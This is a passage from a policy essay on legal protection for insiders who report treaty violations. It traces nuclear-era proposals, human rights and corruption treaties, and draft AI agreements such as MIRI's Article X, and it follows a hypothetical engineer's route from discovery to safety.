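Melman thought even half this support would be enough. But the last question made reporting sound easy. It was about "someone" secretly trying to make forbidden weapons, and did not suggest that this person might work for the respondent's own government or that reporting them might lead to prison. Melman had no figures for the Soviet Union, where he expected little help from the public unless political conditions changed.

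In the same year, two American lawyers, Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, drafted treaty language for the idea in *World Peace Through World Law*. Anyone who knew of a violation would have to report it to a United Nations inspection service. The General Assembly would make rules on rewards for informants and on asylum for them and their families, and no nation could punish them directly or indirectly. Louis Henkin, whose study of American law accompanied Melman's, was more sceptical and found "an air of unreality" in discussions that might entail an end to security classification and espionage prosecutions.

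Szilard (1961), in *On Disarmament*, partly avoided this objection by delaying his scheme until disarmament had gone so far that no military secrets needed protection. The American president would then tell the public that any hidden bombs must be the work of over-zealous subordinates, and that finding them was a patriotic duty. An informant who exposed a major violation would receive a million dollars, tax-free, and could take the money and their family abroad. Szilard had discussed the general idea with Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in October 1960. After further talks in Moscow, he was convinced that the Soviet government would seriously consider it.

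He saw two problems. People would stop looking if there was nothing to find, and Soviet citizens would not believe that subordinates had acted against orders. He therefore suggested that the American government turn the search into a game:

1. Small committees would hide some real bombs and rockets, and earn a yearly bonus for as long as each stayed hidden.
2. The government would give an international commission numbered, sealed envelopes. Some would describe where a bomb was and how the committee had hidden it, while others would contain a blank sheet.
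3. When a citizen found a bomb, the government would identify the matching envelope. If there was none, the bomb was not part of the game.
4. Other countries could open a random sample of envelopes to estimate how long hidden bombs usually escaped notice.

If half the bombs in the game were found each year, a government that hid ten more outside the game would have about one chance in a thousand ($0.5^{10}$) of keeping them all secret for a year, assuming each discovery was independent. The game would also protect informants in a way that a statute cannot, because a citizen who found a bomb could report it without accusing the government of anything. Its weakness is the assumption that a government could hide real contraband no better than the bombs in the game. A government could choose more loyal people for the real work and threaten them with prison. An AI treaty would also leave governments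 with many legitimate military secrets, so it would not meet Szilard's starting condition.

Interest in these schemes declined as Americans worried about spying and governments acquired surveillance aircraft and satellites. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the atomic bomb project, revived the idea in 1992 and named it societal verification. He distinguished between insiders, who might notice unusual recruitment, purchases or research, and members of the public living near a nuclear site. He wanted the disarmament treaty to include a specific clause requiring national law to make reporting a right and a civic duty.

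Rotblat admitted that many people would see an informant as a traitor, and he called for loyalty to mankind above loyalty to one's country. Ken Alibek's early career shows how much Rotblat was asking of people. When Alibek joined the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1975, he learned that the work violated a treaty. But he also heard that the United States had its own secret programme, and he had no difficulty taking part. A legal duty to report would probably not have changed his mind while he believed the Americans were doing the same work.

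Since 1992, outsiders have made much more progress than insiders. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* describes how independent analysts, mostly in Western countries, now use commercial satellite images and online data to look for suspicious nuclear sites. They tend to look at countries that Western governments already distrust. An analyst in Washington who studies a foreign reactor takes a much smaller personal risk than a technician who works inside it.

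### Article VII of the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention

The clearest attempt to turn these proposals into law is a draft treaty for abolishing nuclear weapons. Weiss recalls in *Taking the Law Seriously* (2011) that he and other lawyers, doctors and scientists wrote it to show that such a treaty was feasible, and that some of them took the role of sceptics during the drafting. They finished in 1997. The revised text is attached to the *Letter dated 17 December 2007 from the Permanent Representatives of Costa Rica and Malaysia* (United Nations, 2008). Square brackets mark alternatives and wording that not all the drafters accepted.

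Article VII sets out the rights and duties of individuals. "The Agency" is the treaty body that the draft would create.

| Paragraph | Promise or duty | Who would have to carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Everyone must report violations to the Agency, despite any secrecy law or employment contract | The informant, and national courts |
| 5 (in brackets) | Reports stay confidential until formal charges, except where an investigation requires otherwise | The Agency |
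| 6 and 7 | Informants keep their civil and political rights and lose no privileges for reporting | The accused state |
| 8 | Nobody may be arrested, prosecuted or tried for informing the Agency or a national authority | The accused state's police and courts |
| 9 | Employers may not discriminate against informants | Employers and national courts |
| 10 | An informant may appeal to the Agency against a national decision, and its ruling is final | The Agency, then the accused state |
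| 11 | Informants in danger have a right of asylum in all other member states | The other member states |
| 12 (in brackets) | The Agency may pay for important information | Its Executive Council |
| 13 | People who confess to a violation before the Agency hears of it may escape punishment | The Agency |

Paragraph 4 would give the engineer a legal duty that ranked above her duty of secrecy. None of the defendants in Germany, Israel or Russia had such a duty. How much this helped her would depend on whether treaties take direct effect in her country's law. The draft requires every member to pass the necessary laws, including protection for informants. Weiss suspects this requirement goes too far because it could delay abolition. But it would be essential for an informant in Britain, where treaties do not take direct effect and judges would otherwise have to apply the old secrecy statutes.

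The immunity in paragraph 8 is broad, but it has gaps:

- It protects someone who "provides" information. If police arrested the engineer on her way to the Agency, prosecutors could argue that the protection had not yet begun.
- It prevents prosecution for the report itself. She might still face charges for copying files, or for keeping other secret papers at home, as Grigory Pasko did.
- It covers reports to the Agency or to the national authority, the office that each government sets up to deal with the Agency. It does not cover newspapers, and a report to the national authority could alert the officials she was accusing.

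The drafters also disagreed about whether paragraph 8 should protect only people who report "in good faith". The paragraph would cover someone who knowingly lied if it omitted those words, but including them would mean a prosecutor could dispute the engineer's motives, and settling that dispute might require the trial that the paragraph is meant to prevent.

Paragraph 7 could be more useful than it looks, because a security clearance is a privilege. A government that withdrew a person's clearance because they reported a violation would be breaching the treaty.

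Paragraph 13 would matter to her because she had helped run the prohibited project. The Agency would consider how serious the violation was and whether she confessed in time to prevent or reverse its effects. This gives people a reason to come forward early. But exemption is not guaranteed, and she could not know whether a colleague had already reported the same thing. Weiss notes that it would be "rather unusual" for an international agency to have such judicial or prosecutorial power.

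### Enforcing the promises against the accused state

Most of these protections would depend on the government that the informant had exposed. The appeal in paragraph 10 is the most far-reaching, because it would let an international agency overrule a national court. The Agency would also have a strong interest in protecting its sources. But if it ruled that the engineer should go free, her release would still depend on her own government.

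Article VII does not specify which part of the Agency would hear the appeal. The Executive Council would be a poor choice because a government on it could help judge an appeal by someone who had accused that government. The council would have 44 members, including every member state with nuclear weapons, and would need a two-thirds majority for important decisions. It would also decide on payments to informants.

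If the state ignored the ruling, the Agency could consult, negotiate and recommend sanctions, or take a grave case to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. Each of the Security Council's five permanent members has nuclear weapons and could veto action there. States could take a legal dispute to the International Court of Justice if both sides agreed. An optional protocol makes settlement compulsory, but a government planning to cheat would have little reason to sign it.

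Personal liability might deter officials more. The draft makes certain violations crimes for which individuals can stand trial, and Weiss suggests that any member state should be able to try the accused if their own country does not. Article VII does not make it a crime to punish an informant. If it did, and if Weiss's suggestion applied to that crime, a prosecutor or prison director who held the engineer could face arrest on a trip abroad.

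### Asylum without a duty to let the person leave

The asylum clause would remove several of the obstacles that Edward Snowden and Mordechai Vanunu faced. The engineer would not need to prove persecution for a political opinion, and every other member state would have to protect her. A small country that did so could tell her government that the treaty required it to.

Paragraphs 6 and 7 protect people who report a "suspected violation", but the asylum clause refers only to "a violation". If the inspectors found nothing, a host government could argue that the person who made the report had no right to stay. The clause also leaves out relatives, whom Clark and Sohn had included in 1958.

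Article VII does not expressly oblige the accused state to let her leave. She could rely on paragraph 6, because the right to leave one's country is a civil right under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. But the covenant allows restrictions necessary for national security. Paragraph 7 would forbid a travel ban that the government imposed because of her report. It would offer less protection against the restrictions that Russia and China place on people with access to secrets, since those apply before anyone has reported anything.

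A government can also act before the report arrives. In September 2013 Chinese authorities detained the activist Cao Shunli at Beijing airport as she was leaving for a human rights course in Geneva. She had campaigned for citizens to have a say in China's reports to the UN. She became seriously ill in custody and died in March 2014.

A better clause would require the state to let an informant and close relatives leave the country within a few days of a request from the treaty body, whose staff could accompany them to the border. A government willing to hide weapons might refuse, but everyone could see that breach, while the original violation might still be hard to prove.

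### The Rotblat clause in the nuclear ban treaty

Negotiators could have adopted part of this scheme in 2017, when about 130 states met at the United Nations to write a treaty banning nuclear weapons. That June, Mian, Patton and Glaser (2017), in *Addressing Verification in the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, proposed a "Rotblat clause" that would have required each member to pass laws obliging citizens to report prohibited activities and protecting those who did. They thought insiders would be especially important for exposing weapons research, and the same is likely true of AI research.

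The negotiators did not agree to the clause. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* gives no reason, but the circumstances suggest several. The proposal came after the first draft of the treaty, and the conference adopted the final text on 7 July. States were already divided over how much verification the treaty should include. None of the nine countries with nuclear weapons took part, and 123 of the participants already had comprehensive safeguards agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency. For most of them, a clause about informants would have imposed a new domestic obligation to help detect a violation they did not expect to commit.

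The treaty took effect in January 2021. Article 5 requires members to prevent and punish prohibited activities by people under their jurisdiction, but does not require them to protect anyone who reports such activities. This omission has had little effect so far because the states most likely to have nuclear violations to hide have not joined. It would matter much more in an AI treaty that included the countries with the largest AI programmes.

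### Protection for people who report torture

Governments have accepted strong protection for informants in at least one treaty. The Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture, in force since 2006, lets a UN subcommittee visit prisons and other places of detention and interview people in private. Article 15 forbids officials to "order, apply, permit or tolerate any sanction" against someone for giving the subcommittee information, "whether true or false".

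With those last words, the engineer would not have to prove that her suspicion was reasonable or that she had acted in good faith, as she would under almost every other protection for informants. She would be protected even if she was wrong about what her government had declared, a mistake that could send her to prison under section 97b of Germany's Criminal Code.

The obvious objection is that this protects liars. The drafters seem to have accepted that because prison officials who could punish false statements could call any statement false. A lie does limited damage if inspectors check what they hear before acting on it. The damage could be greater in arms control, where a false accusation might bring inspectors into a sensitive military site or start a crisis between rivals. A treaty body could reduce that danger by asking for supporting evidence before inspecting, without allowing anyone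 to punish the source.

The subcommittee has few ways to enforce Article 15. In October 2017 it suspended a visit to Rwanda, complaining of obstruction and fearing reprisals against people it had interviewed, and it abandoned the visit the following year. Leaving drew attention to the problem, but it ended the interviews and did not directly help the people who had already spoken. If a state refuses to cooperate, the Committee against Torture may publish the subcommittee's report or make a public statement. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the protocol.

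### Belarus and the Aarhus Convention

The Aarhus Convention of 1998 gives the public the right to obtain environmental information, take part in decisions and be heard in court. Under Article 3(8), member states must ensure that people who exercise these rights are not penalised, persecuted or harassed for doing so. Individuals can complain to a compliance committee.

The best test of this clause is a case from Belarus, where activists opposed a new nuclear power station. In July 2012 the authorities arrested Andrey Ozharovsky, a Russian nuclear physicist, and Tatyana Novikova, a Belarusian campaigner, on their way to deliver a protest letter to the Russian embassy in Minsk. Both spent several days in jail, and Belarus then expelled Ozharovsky. The compliance committee found in 2017 that Belarus had breached Article 3(8).

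Belarus did not change course. In August 2021 its supreme court dissolved Ecohome, an environmental group involved in the case. That October the convention's other members decided to suspend Belarus's special rights under it unless Belarus restored the group. Belarus withdrew from the convention in 2022. The procedure had worked as designed, but it took years, and the activists ended up losing their right to complain. The Model Convention forbids withdrawal, so a state could not escape it this way. But that draft would take effect only after every nuclear-armed state had ratified it, and the ban on leaving gives those states another reason not to ratify.

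The members created a faster procedure partly because of the long delay. In 2021 they established a Special Rapporteur on environmental defenders, and in June 2022 they elected Michel Forst, a French human rights specialist. People can approach him before they have tried their national courts, or when they face an imminent threat. He can contact the government at once, ask for protective measures and make the case public.

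Forst cannot compel a government to act. In 2024 he objected to Britain's treatment of Daniel Shaw, a climate activist on trial over plans to block a motorway. The court sentenced Shaw to four years in prison, which an appeal court reduced to three in March 2025. Shaw was a protester with no official secrets, so his case shows more about how the Rapporteur works than about what he could do for an insider. The convention also lets governments withhold information whose release would harm national defence, and an engineer who disclosed it anyway would struggle to show that she was exercising a right under the convention.

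### Corruption and international crimes

Far more states have joined the UN Convention against Corruption, but its protection for informants is weaker. Article 33 requires each of them only to "consider" protecting people who report corruption to the competent authorities in good faith and on reasonable grounds, so a government could comply by considering the matter and doing nothing. Article 32 is firmer for witnesses who testify in criminal cases. It obliges states to take appropriate measures within their means against retaliation, which may include relocating witnesses. In December 2023 the member states adopted a resolution in Atlanta on protecting people who report corruption, but it did not make the protection in Article 33 compulsory.

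Russia ratified the convention in 2006. Two years later Sergei Magnitsky, a Moscow tax adviser, gave investigators evidence about a $230 million tax fraud that he suspected involved officials. Police arrested him that November for alleged tax evasion, and he died in custody a year later. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2019 that Russia had failed to protect his life, but accepted that there had been grounds to suspect him when he was arrested.

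The response that affected the officials most immediately came from outside the convention. In 2012 the United States passed a law to freeze the American assets of people it held responsible and bar them from the country. Such sanctions do not need the cooperation of the state that punished the informant. An arms treaty could commit its members to impose them on officials who retaliate, though governments might still hesitate to sanction officials of a powerful state.

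The International Criminal Court offers more practical help. Anyone may send information to its prosecutor, and its founding treaty requires a unit to protect witnesses and anyone else their testimony puts at risk. The court can arrange for other countries to take them in. Even so, its case against Uhuru Kenyatta, who was accused of crimes against humanity during the violence that followed Kenya's 2007 election, collapsed after he became the country's president. Several witnesses withdrew or changed their accounts, and in December 2014 the prosecutor dropped the charges, complaining that the Kenyan government had withheld evidence. Kenyatta denied the charges throughout.

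### The gap in arms control

Clauses like these are absent from the main arms control treaties in force, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions, the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, and the nuclear ban treaty. An insider who wanted to report a violation of any of them would depend on national law or the general human rights treaties for protection.

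Verification under these treaties is mainly a matter between governments. The International Atomic Energy Agency began to use more intelligence and public information after it failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear work before the 1991 Gulf War, but as late as 2009 it had no formal channel for individual scientists to report violations. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, only a member state can request a challenge inspection, the kind meant for suspected cheating. A chemist with evidence would therefore have to persuade a foreign government to request one.

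Governments have some good reasons for caution. An agency that accepted reports from anyone would have to sort true reports from false ones, and acting on a false one could be politically damaging. Foreign intelligence services might also pass information through supposed whistleblowers. When an Iranian opposition group exposed the Natanz uranium enrichment site in 2002, there was credible evidence that a foreign government had supplied the information. But the site was real, so the information was useful regardless of its source.

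Self-interest probably explains more of the resistance. Governments are glad to give inspectors information about their rivals, but are less willing to create a channel their own employees could use against the government. The interview rules in the Chemical Weapons Convention reflect this, since inspectors may question staff at a site only in the presence of representatives of the inspected state. If an AI treaty copied that rule, the engineer could lawfully meet the inspectors, but an official from her own government would hear every answer.

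## Draft AI agreements that promise protection to informants

No treaty limits AI development, so governments have not yet had to decide whether their officials may listen while inspectors interview an engineer. Researchers have drafted possible terms, and one of the fullest drafts would let the interviewee's home state oversee the interview, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. But it would also give insiders a separate, confidential way to report violations.

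### Calls for international rules in late 2026

At the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by credible and independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control.

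The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that countries needed common methods for evaluating and verifying AI risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also repeated his call for governments to start negotiating a binding agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. Formal treaty talks had not begun even on that narrower and older issue.

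The United States has relied on voluntary promises. In September 2026, President Donald Trump brought together leading AI executives, who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation (The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026)). If a company broke such a promise, an employee would have no treaty partner or inspector to tell.

Companies, rather than governments, build the most capable publicly known AI models. But armed forces already use AI for tasks from gathering intelligence to choosing targets, and they presumably keep much of this work secret. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that governments will be involved in major future AI projects. If they are right, more of the people able to notice a violation will work under secrecy laws, and the case of the engineer in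 the state-run AI programme will become more realistic.

### What Article X would promise

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states. The treaty would prohibit training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above $10^{22}$. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a monitored facility. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate verification, and an Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would make the main decisions. The institute acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

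Article X protects anyone who, in good faith, gives the coalition or a member state credible information about an actual, attempted or planned violation. Its examples include hidden chips, undeclared data centres and false declarations, so the engineer's report would qualify. The article covers employees, contractors, public officials and suppliers. It also covers relatives and close associates who help an informant or are in danger because of the report.

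Member states would have four main duties towards these people:

- They must prohibit and prevent reprisals, including dismissal, threats, criminal proceedings, imprisonment and restrictions on movement.
- They must treat any contract term that limits a protected report as void. This includes non-disclosure agreements.
- They must protect informants' identities and set up reporting channels that work with the Technical Body's own secure channel, which can accept anonymous reports.
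- They must offer asylum or humanitarian protection to informants and their families, provide safe-conduct papers and coordinate their journey.

Some of these protections improve on the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, whose asylum clause left out relatives. Article X covers planned violations, so an insider could report a training run before it began. Punishing an informant, or revealing their name without authority, would itself violate the agreement.

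Article X does not specify who decides whether a report is "credible" and made in "good faith", and an accused government would probably deny that it was. The UN protocol on torture avoids this dispute by protecting people whether their information is true or false. Article X also does not protect someone who goes to a newspaper.

A second version of *Article X* is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It promises informants almost exactly the same protection, but reports would go to a new agency, the ISIA. More importantly, the online version requires only a majority of the Executive Council to approve inspections of suspected sites, while the November draft requires a consensus. With two members on the council, both rules would require two votes. The majority rule would help only once the council had grown enough for the other members to outvote an accused government.

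### Contract terms and secrecy statutes

Article X leaves unclear whether the engineer would still be breaking the law at home. It lists "civil or criminal actions" and imprisonment among the reprisals that states must prevent. On a natural reading, a government that prosecuted her for sending her report would violate the agreement, even if its secrecy law prohibited the report. But the article expressly cancels only contract terms, whereas the Model Convention would have expressly overridden secrecy laws.

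Her government could use this difference against her by arguing that trying her under a general secrecy law is ordinary law enforcement, since it would have charged anyone who disclosed the same facts. It could add that the drafters could have cancelled other duties of silence but chose to cancel only those created by contract.

In a dispute between states, the engineer's argument should prevail. If her government were right, the ban on criminal proceedings would cover little more than invented charges. It would fail to protect informants in military and intelligence projects, where the drafters expect other evidence to be scarcest. But in a country where treaties do not take direct effect, a national court would apply the secrecy statute until parliament changed it, and Article X does not explicitly require that change. Article IX does require governments to pass whatever laws they need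 to punish prohibited research. A government could therefore meet its explicit duties to legislate by making that research a crime, without changing the secrecy law used to prosecute informants.

One more sentence would fix most of this. It could provide that a report to the Technical Body is not an offence under any law on state secrets, espionage or treason, and require each state to amend its laws before the agreement takes effect. It should also cover the steps needed to make a report, such as copying a page that shows the size of the training run.

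### State secrets and the two governments that receive everything

The same article requires the Technical Body's information division to protect any state secrets it learns. This duty binds the people who receive information, not the informant, and it would be pointless if no secrets could lawfully reach them. The engineer could make both points in reply if a prosecutor cited the duty as proof that the agreement left secrecy law unchanged. The duty should also help the engineer because a secret that inspectors must guard does less harm than one published in a newspaper.

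Paragraph 4 of Article X undermines that argument. It requires the Technical Body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, including reports, without filtering or withholding anything. The two countries want this so that each can check the other for itself. It would have serious consequences for informants:

- If the engineer is American or Chinese, her own government will receive her report.
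- If she comes anywhere else, her report will go to two foreign governments. A German prosecutor could then argue that the Technical Body was their intermediary, which would bring her within section 97a of the Criminal Code and its penalty for treason.

Article X also allows the Technical Body to disclose an informant's identity only when strictly necessary. A lawyer could argue that this specific rule limits the general one in paragraph 4, but the words "does not filter or withhold" suggest otherwise. Anonymous reporting would reduce the danger but not remove it. American investigators say they identified Ian Brinksman by checking who had opened five classified reports, and the engineer's team might be just as easy to search.

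The online version contains no equivalent of paragraph 4. If the United States and China insist on keeping the paragraph, they could at least exempt informants' names and the original wording of their reports. The Technical Body would then pass on only a summary, with details such as the location of a suspected site and the number of chips there.

### Visits to a building that the other side controls

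Baker and colleagues start from an earlier problem, which is how a closely watched employee could contact inspectors at all. Encryption protects a message on its way across the internet. It does not help someone whose computer the government has tampered with, or whose desk is in view of a camera. They therefore propose meetings in person, in a building that the inspecting side has physically secured. It would work roughly as follows:

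1. The government and the inspectors agree on what employees may disclose and which questions inspectors may ask.
2. The government regularly sends relevant staff to the building. Every visit lasts the same time, so a long one does not give an informant away.
3. Each employee reads the government's declarations about their own work on a specially prepared computer. Representatives of both sides watch the room but cannot see the screen.
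4. The employee tells the inspectors whether the declarations are correct. Employees may describe a violation in general terms and explain where to look, but may not hand over digital copies of models, data or code outside a system that keeps them confidential.

The third step would let the engineer check what her government had declared, which she might not learn from her own work. Inspectors would also see her alone, whereas the institute's draft allows her home state to oversee interviews "to ensure no misconduct". Misconduct is a reasonable concern, because foreign interviewers might press her for technical secrets. Baker and colleagues would instead let the government ask its employees afterwards whether the inspectors kept to the agreed questions.

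The scheme depends heavily on whom the government sends. It could not send everyone from the largest suppliers, because the chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud division have about 100,000 employees each. The government could also leave people out or send impostors. Inspectors could compare the names with scientific publications and social media, and test whether visitors have the knowledge their jobs require. An honest visitor might mention colleagues who never seem to be invited.

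A government is unlikely to send staff from a data centre it claims does not exist, so the engineer would probably get a visit only if she also worked at a declared site. But Baker and colleagues list many other people who might know about a hidden site, including construction workers, chip and energy suppliers, and procurement and legal staff. The government may watch some of these people less closely, and ordinary anonymous online communication could be safe enough for those it does.

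As automation leaves fewer human informants, AI models might take over some of the reporting. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments could require developers to train AI engineering models to report violations and refuse to help with them. A government could remove that training, but the people who removed it would then know about the violation. It is uncertain how reliable the models' reports would be, and inspectors would still need evidence that a human could check.

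### Why researchers rate whistleblower programmes so highly

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of many ways to check compliance with an AI agreement. They give their top rating, "High", to whistleblower programmes, including asylum guarantees and channels that can withstand intense state surveillance, and estimate that governments could set these up in under a year. Interviews with AI personnel get the same rating. They rate tamper-resistant devices for monitoring AI chips "Medium" and estimate that these would take two to five years.

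A "High" rating means Scher and Thiergart know of no major technological obstacle. They assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, call their assumptions very optimistic, and say they have low confidence in most of the estimates. The rating is fair as a judgement about technology, because people have reported wrongdoing for centuries without special equipment. But the main obstacles for the engineer are secrecy laws, exit permits and a government that controls the inspectors' access. The rating leaves out most of these because it assumes enormous political will. The estimate of under a year also looks short for surveillance-resistant channels if they need buildings and regular visits like those Baker and colleagues describe.

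*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 mechanisms in four groups, each in rough order of priority but without numerical ratings. It puts whistleblowers first among the ways to find covert projects. It argues that whistleblower programmes are straightforward to set up, intrude little on people's privacy and are hard to misuse for repression. It also recommends rewards and asylum for families.

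The case for relying on insiders is especially strong for research. According to an analysis cited in the paper, developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of the algorithmic innovations used in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The institute's draft would not require monitoring for so few chips. Inspectors would be unlikely to find an experiment that small unless someone told them about it or left a trace online.

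The paper also suggests that national leaders publicly tell their staff to report any prohibited project and refuse orders to join it. Its precedent is a 1973 directive from CIA director James Schlesinger, who ordered every employee to report activities outside the agency's charter. A similar directive would be useful evidence for the engineer, because her government could hardly call her disloyal for doing what its leader had asked. But Schlesinger wanted the reports sent to himself, and a directive that covered only internal reports would not protect her if she went to foreign inspectors.

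### What 30 whistleblowers faced

Beri and Baker collected 30 cases of real informants from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. For each case, they filled in 58 fields about the person, the employer and the disclosure, mostly from interviews and press reports. Where they could not establish a fact, they give a range.

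The most common reprisals were harassment, faced by at least 27% of the whistleblowers, and unjust dismissal, faced by at least 20%. Four people, or 13%, received death threats, and three of them worked for private companies. At least 87% seem to have acted partly for moral reasons, and at least a third also had a grudge. Money was a motive for 27%, although only four people used legal procedures that could have paid them.

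Only four of the 30 sought anonymity. Two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, had leaked classified material and were later identified. Four cases are far too few to estimate how often anonymity fails, but these two are discouraging for an insider with access to state secrets.

Beri and Baker point out that anonymous informants are less likely to become famous, so a sample of well-known cases, 73% of them American, probably understates how many people seek anonymity. The finding about moral motives is more convincing because it agrees with a separate study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers, who mainly cited integrity, justice and altruism even though they stood to earn large rewards.

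A more serious problem for treaty drafters is that the sample includes only people who came forward, so it leaves out anyone whom fear of legal consequences kept silent. Beri and Baker found clear signs that this fear had affected five people in the sample, and could not tell in 13 cases. The study is therefore much better evidence of what informants suffer than of which protection would persuade a frightened engineer to speak.

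Beri and Baker recommend rewards, protection, anonymous reporting and an office that advises people before they decide whether to report. They model the rewards on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also cites as a model. The commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. A treaty body cannot easily fine a government, so member states would need to pay into a fund in advance. They would also need to pay for staff to sort the reports. The commission received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 people.

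An advice office would help the engineer if she could lawfully consult it. Under many secrecy laws, she would commit a crime by describing her problem to an adviser who lacks clearance. A treaty should protect that conversation as well as the final report.

Beri and Baker also suggest giving American S visas to AI whistleblowers from other countries. Their example is someone who reports a breach of American export controls. The visa would suit that person much better than it would suit the engineer.

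### The engineer's route from discovery to safety

Suppose the engineer's country has joined the November draft as written, and she learns that an undeclared data centre is training a model using more than $10^{24}$ FLOP. The table shows what happens next and where her own government could stop her.

| Step | What the draft offers | Does she need her government's consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the violation | A fixed limit on training, and monitoring of all but the smallest groups of chips | No |
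| Sending a report | A secure channel to the Technical Body | No, but her government must change its secrecy law to make the report clearly legal |
| Speaking to inspectors | Interviews that her home state may oversee | Yes |
| Keeping her name secret | A ban on unauthorised disclosure | No, but an American or Chinese government would receive her report |
| Leaving the country | Safe-conduct papers and help with transit | Yes, unless she leaves for some other stated reason |
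| Obtaining asylum | Protection in other member states for her and her family | No, once they are abroad |
| Getting the site inspected | Access within 24 hours of the Executive Council's request | Yes |
| Getting out of prison if arrested | Pressure on her government, including sanctions | Yes |

The fixed limit helps her at the start because a training run of this size is prohibited whether or not anyone declared it, so she does not need to see her government's declarations. The lack of foreign inspectors at the site would be a weaker clue, because the draft allows less physical access and more automatic monitoring at sensitive military sites, and she might not see the monitoring equipment.

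She can then write to the Technical Body without asking anyone's permission. The draft also requires each country to run a domestic reporting channel, but she should avoid hers because the officials who operate it may answer to the people she is accusing.

Leaving is much harder. Other member states can issue safe-conduct papers, but these work only if her own country's border guards accept them. Article X forbids her government to restrict her movement in retaliation, but like the Model Convention, it does not clearly cover travel bans that were already in place. Her best chance is to go abroad for an ordinary reason, with her family if possible, and send the report from there.

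The asylum clause gives the informant fairly strong protection once she has left her country, although the drafters think governments may need to amend or supplement the Refugee Convention to clearly cover AI whistleblowers. The draft does not allocate informants among member states, so each could tell her that another was better placed to take her, as governments did with Edward Snowden. A rule requiring the first state she asks to at least admit her while the others decide would close this gap.

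The inspection also depends on governments. The Executive Council must agree by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto any inspection, including one of their own sites. Other governments would have a veto only if they had joined the council. The accused state must then open the site and approve the individual inspectors. The draft requires access within 24 hours. A government that refused would visibly breach the agreement, and that breach might be almost as useful to the other parties as the inspection.

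A member state that received the engineer's report would do better to request an inspection immediately, because the training might finish while it waited for an explanation. The draft's dispute procedure gives a government up to five days to explain itself, whereas 10,000 H100s at 40% of their peak speed could complete a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP in less than three days. Even if the run had ended, inspectors could still find the chips, which would be illegal at an unmonitored site. Officials from another member state may search vehicles leaving the site during the 24 hours, which would make it harder to remove the chips.

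If her government arrested her before she left, she could not bring a complaint herself, so another member state would have to raise her case. The Executive Council could then require more monitoring, make her government give up AI chips or call for sanctions. The draft's list of measures is open-ended, so the council could presumably also demand her release, but it would have no means of enforcing this. The draft permits states to use force as a last resort, but only to stop the development of superintelligence, so they could not use it to free an informant.

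The draft would therefore help the engineer most if she were already abroad with her family and came from a country outside the Executive Council. It would help her least if she were at home in the United States or China, the two countries whose secret projects would worry the coalition most.

### Whether such clauses license espionage

A government's security service would object that Article X gives foreign recruiters a good way to approach potential spies. A rival's intelligence officer could tell an engineer that the treaty protects anything she passes on about hidden chips, and later ask for the design of the model. Article X makes this easier because it protects reports to any member state, not just to the Technical Body. If states also paid for the information, it would be hard to tell an honest informant from a hired spy.

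Baker and colleagues offer a good answer for their own scheme. A government that agrees in advance to the place, the questions and the limits of the answers is not a victim of spying, even if it dislikes what an employee reports. It keeps its models and code and gives up only information about whether it is keeping its promises. The other parties will look for that information anyway. The institute's draft expects states to use their intelligence services to check on one another, and forbids them to hide activities from satellites and similar methods. A lawful channel at least gives an employee with a troubled conscience an alternative to a foreign spy agency.

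This answer works less well for Article X, which sets no limit on what an informant may disclose. The drafters could adopt Baker and colleagues' limits by listing the facts a protected report may contain, such as the location of a site, the number of chips, the size and dates of a training run, and the names of those who ordered it. They could also protect reports to a foreign government only if the Technical Body had not responded within a few days. The engineer would have less choice about whom to tell, but other governments would be more likely to accept the clause, and her own would find it harder to call her a spy.

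Strict limits can endanger honest people, because a frightened insider copying files in a hurry may take too much. If the engineer sent the data centre's coordinates and a folder that included some of the model's code, she should keep her protection for the coordinates and answer only for the code. Her government might still seek a long sentence for the code to punish her for the report. The agreement would need to cap the penalty for such mistakes, or prosecutors could convict her over other papers in her possession, as happened to Grigory Pasko.
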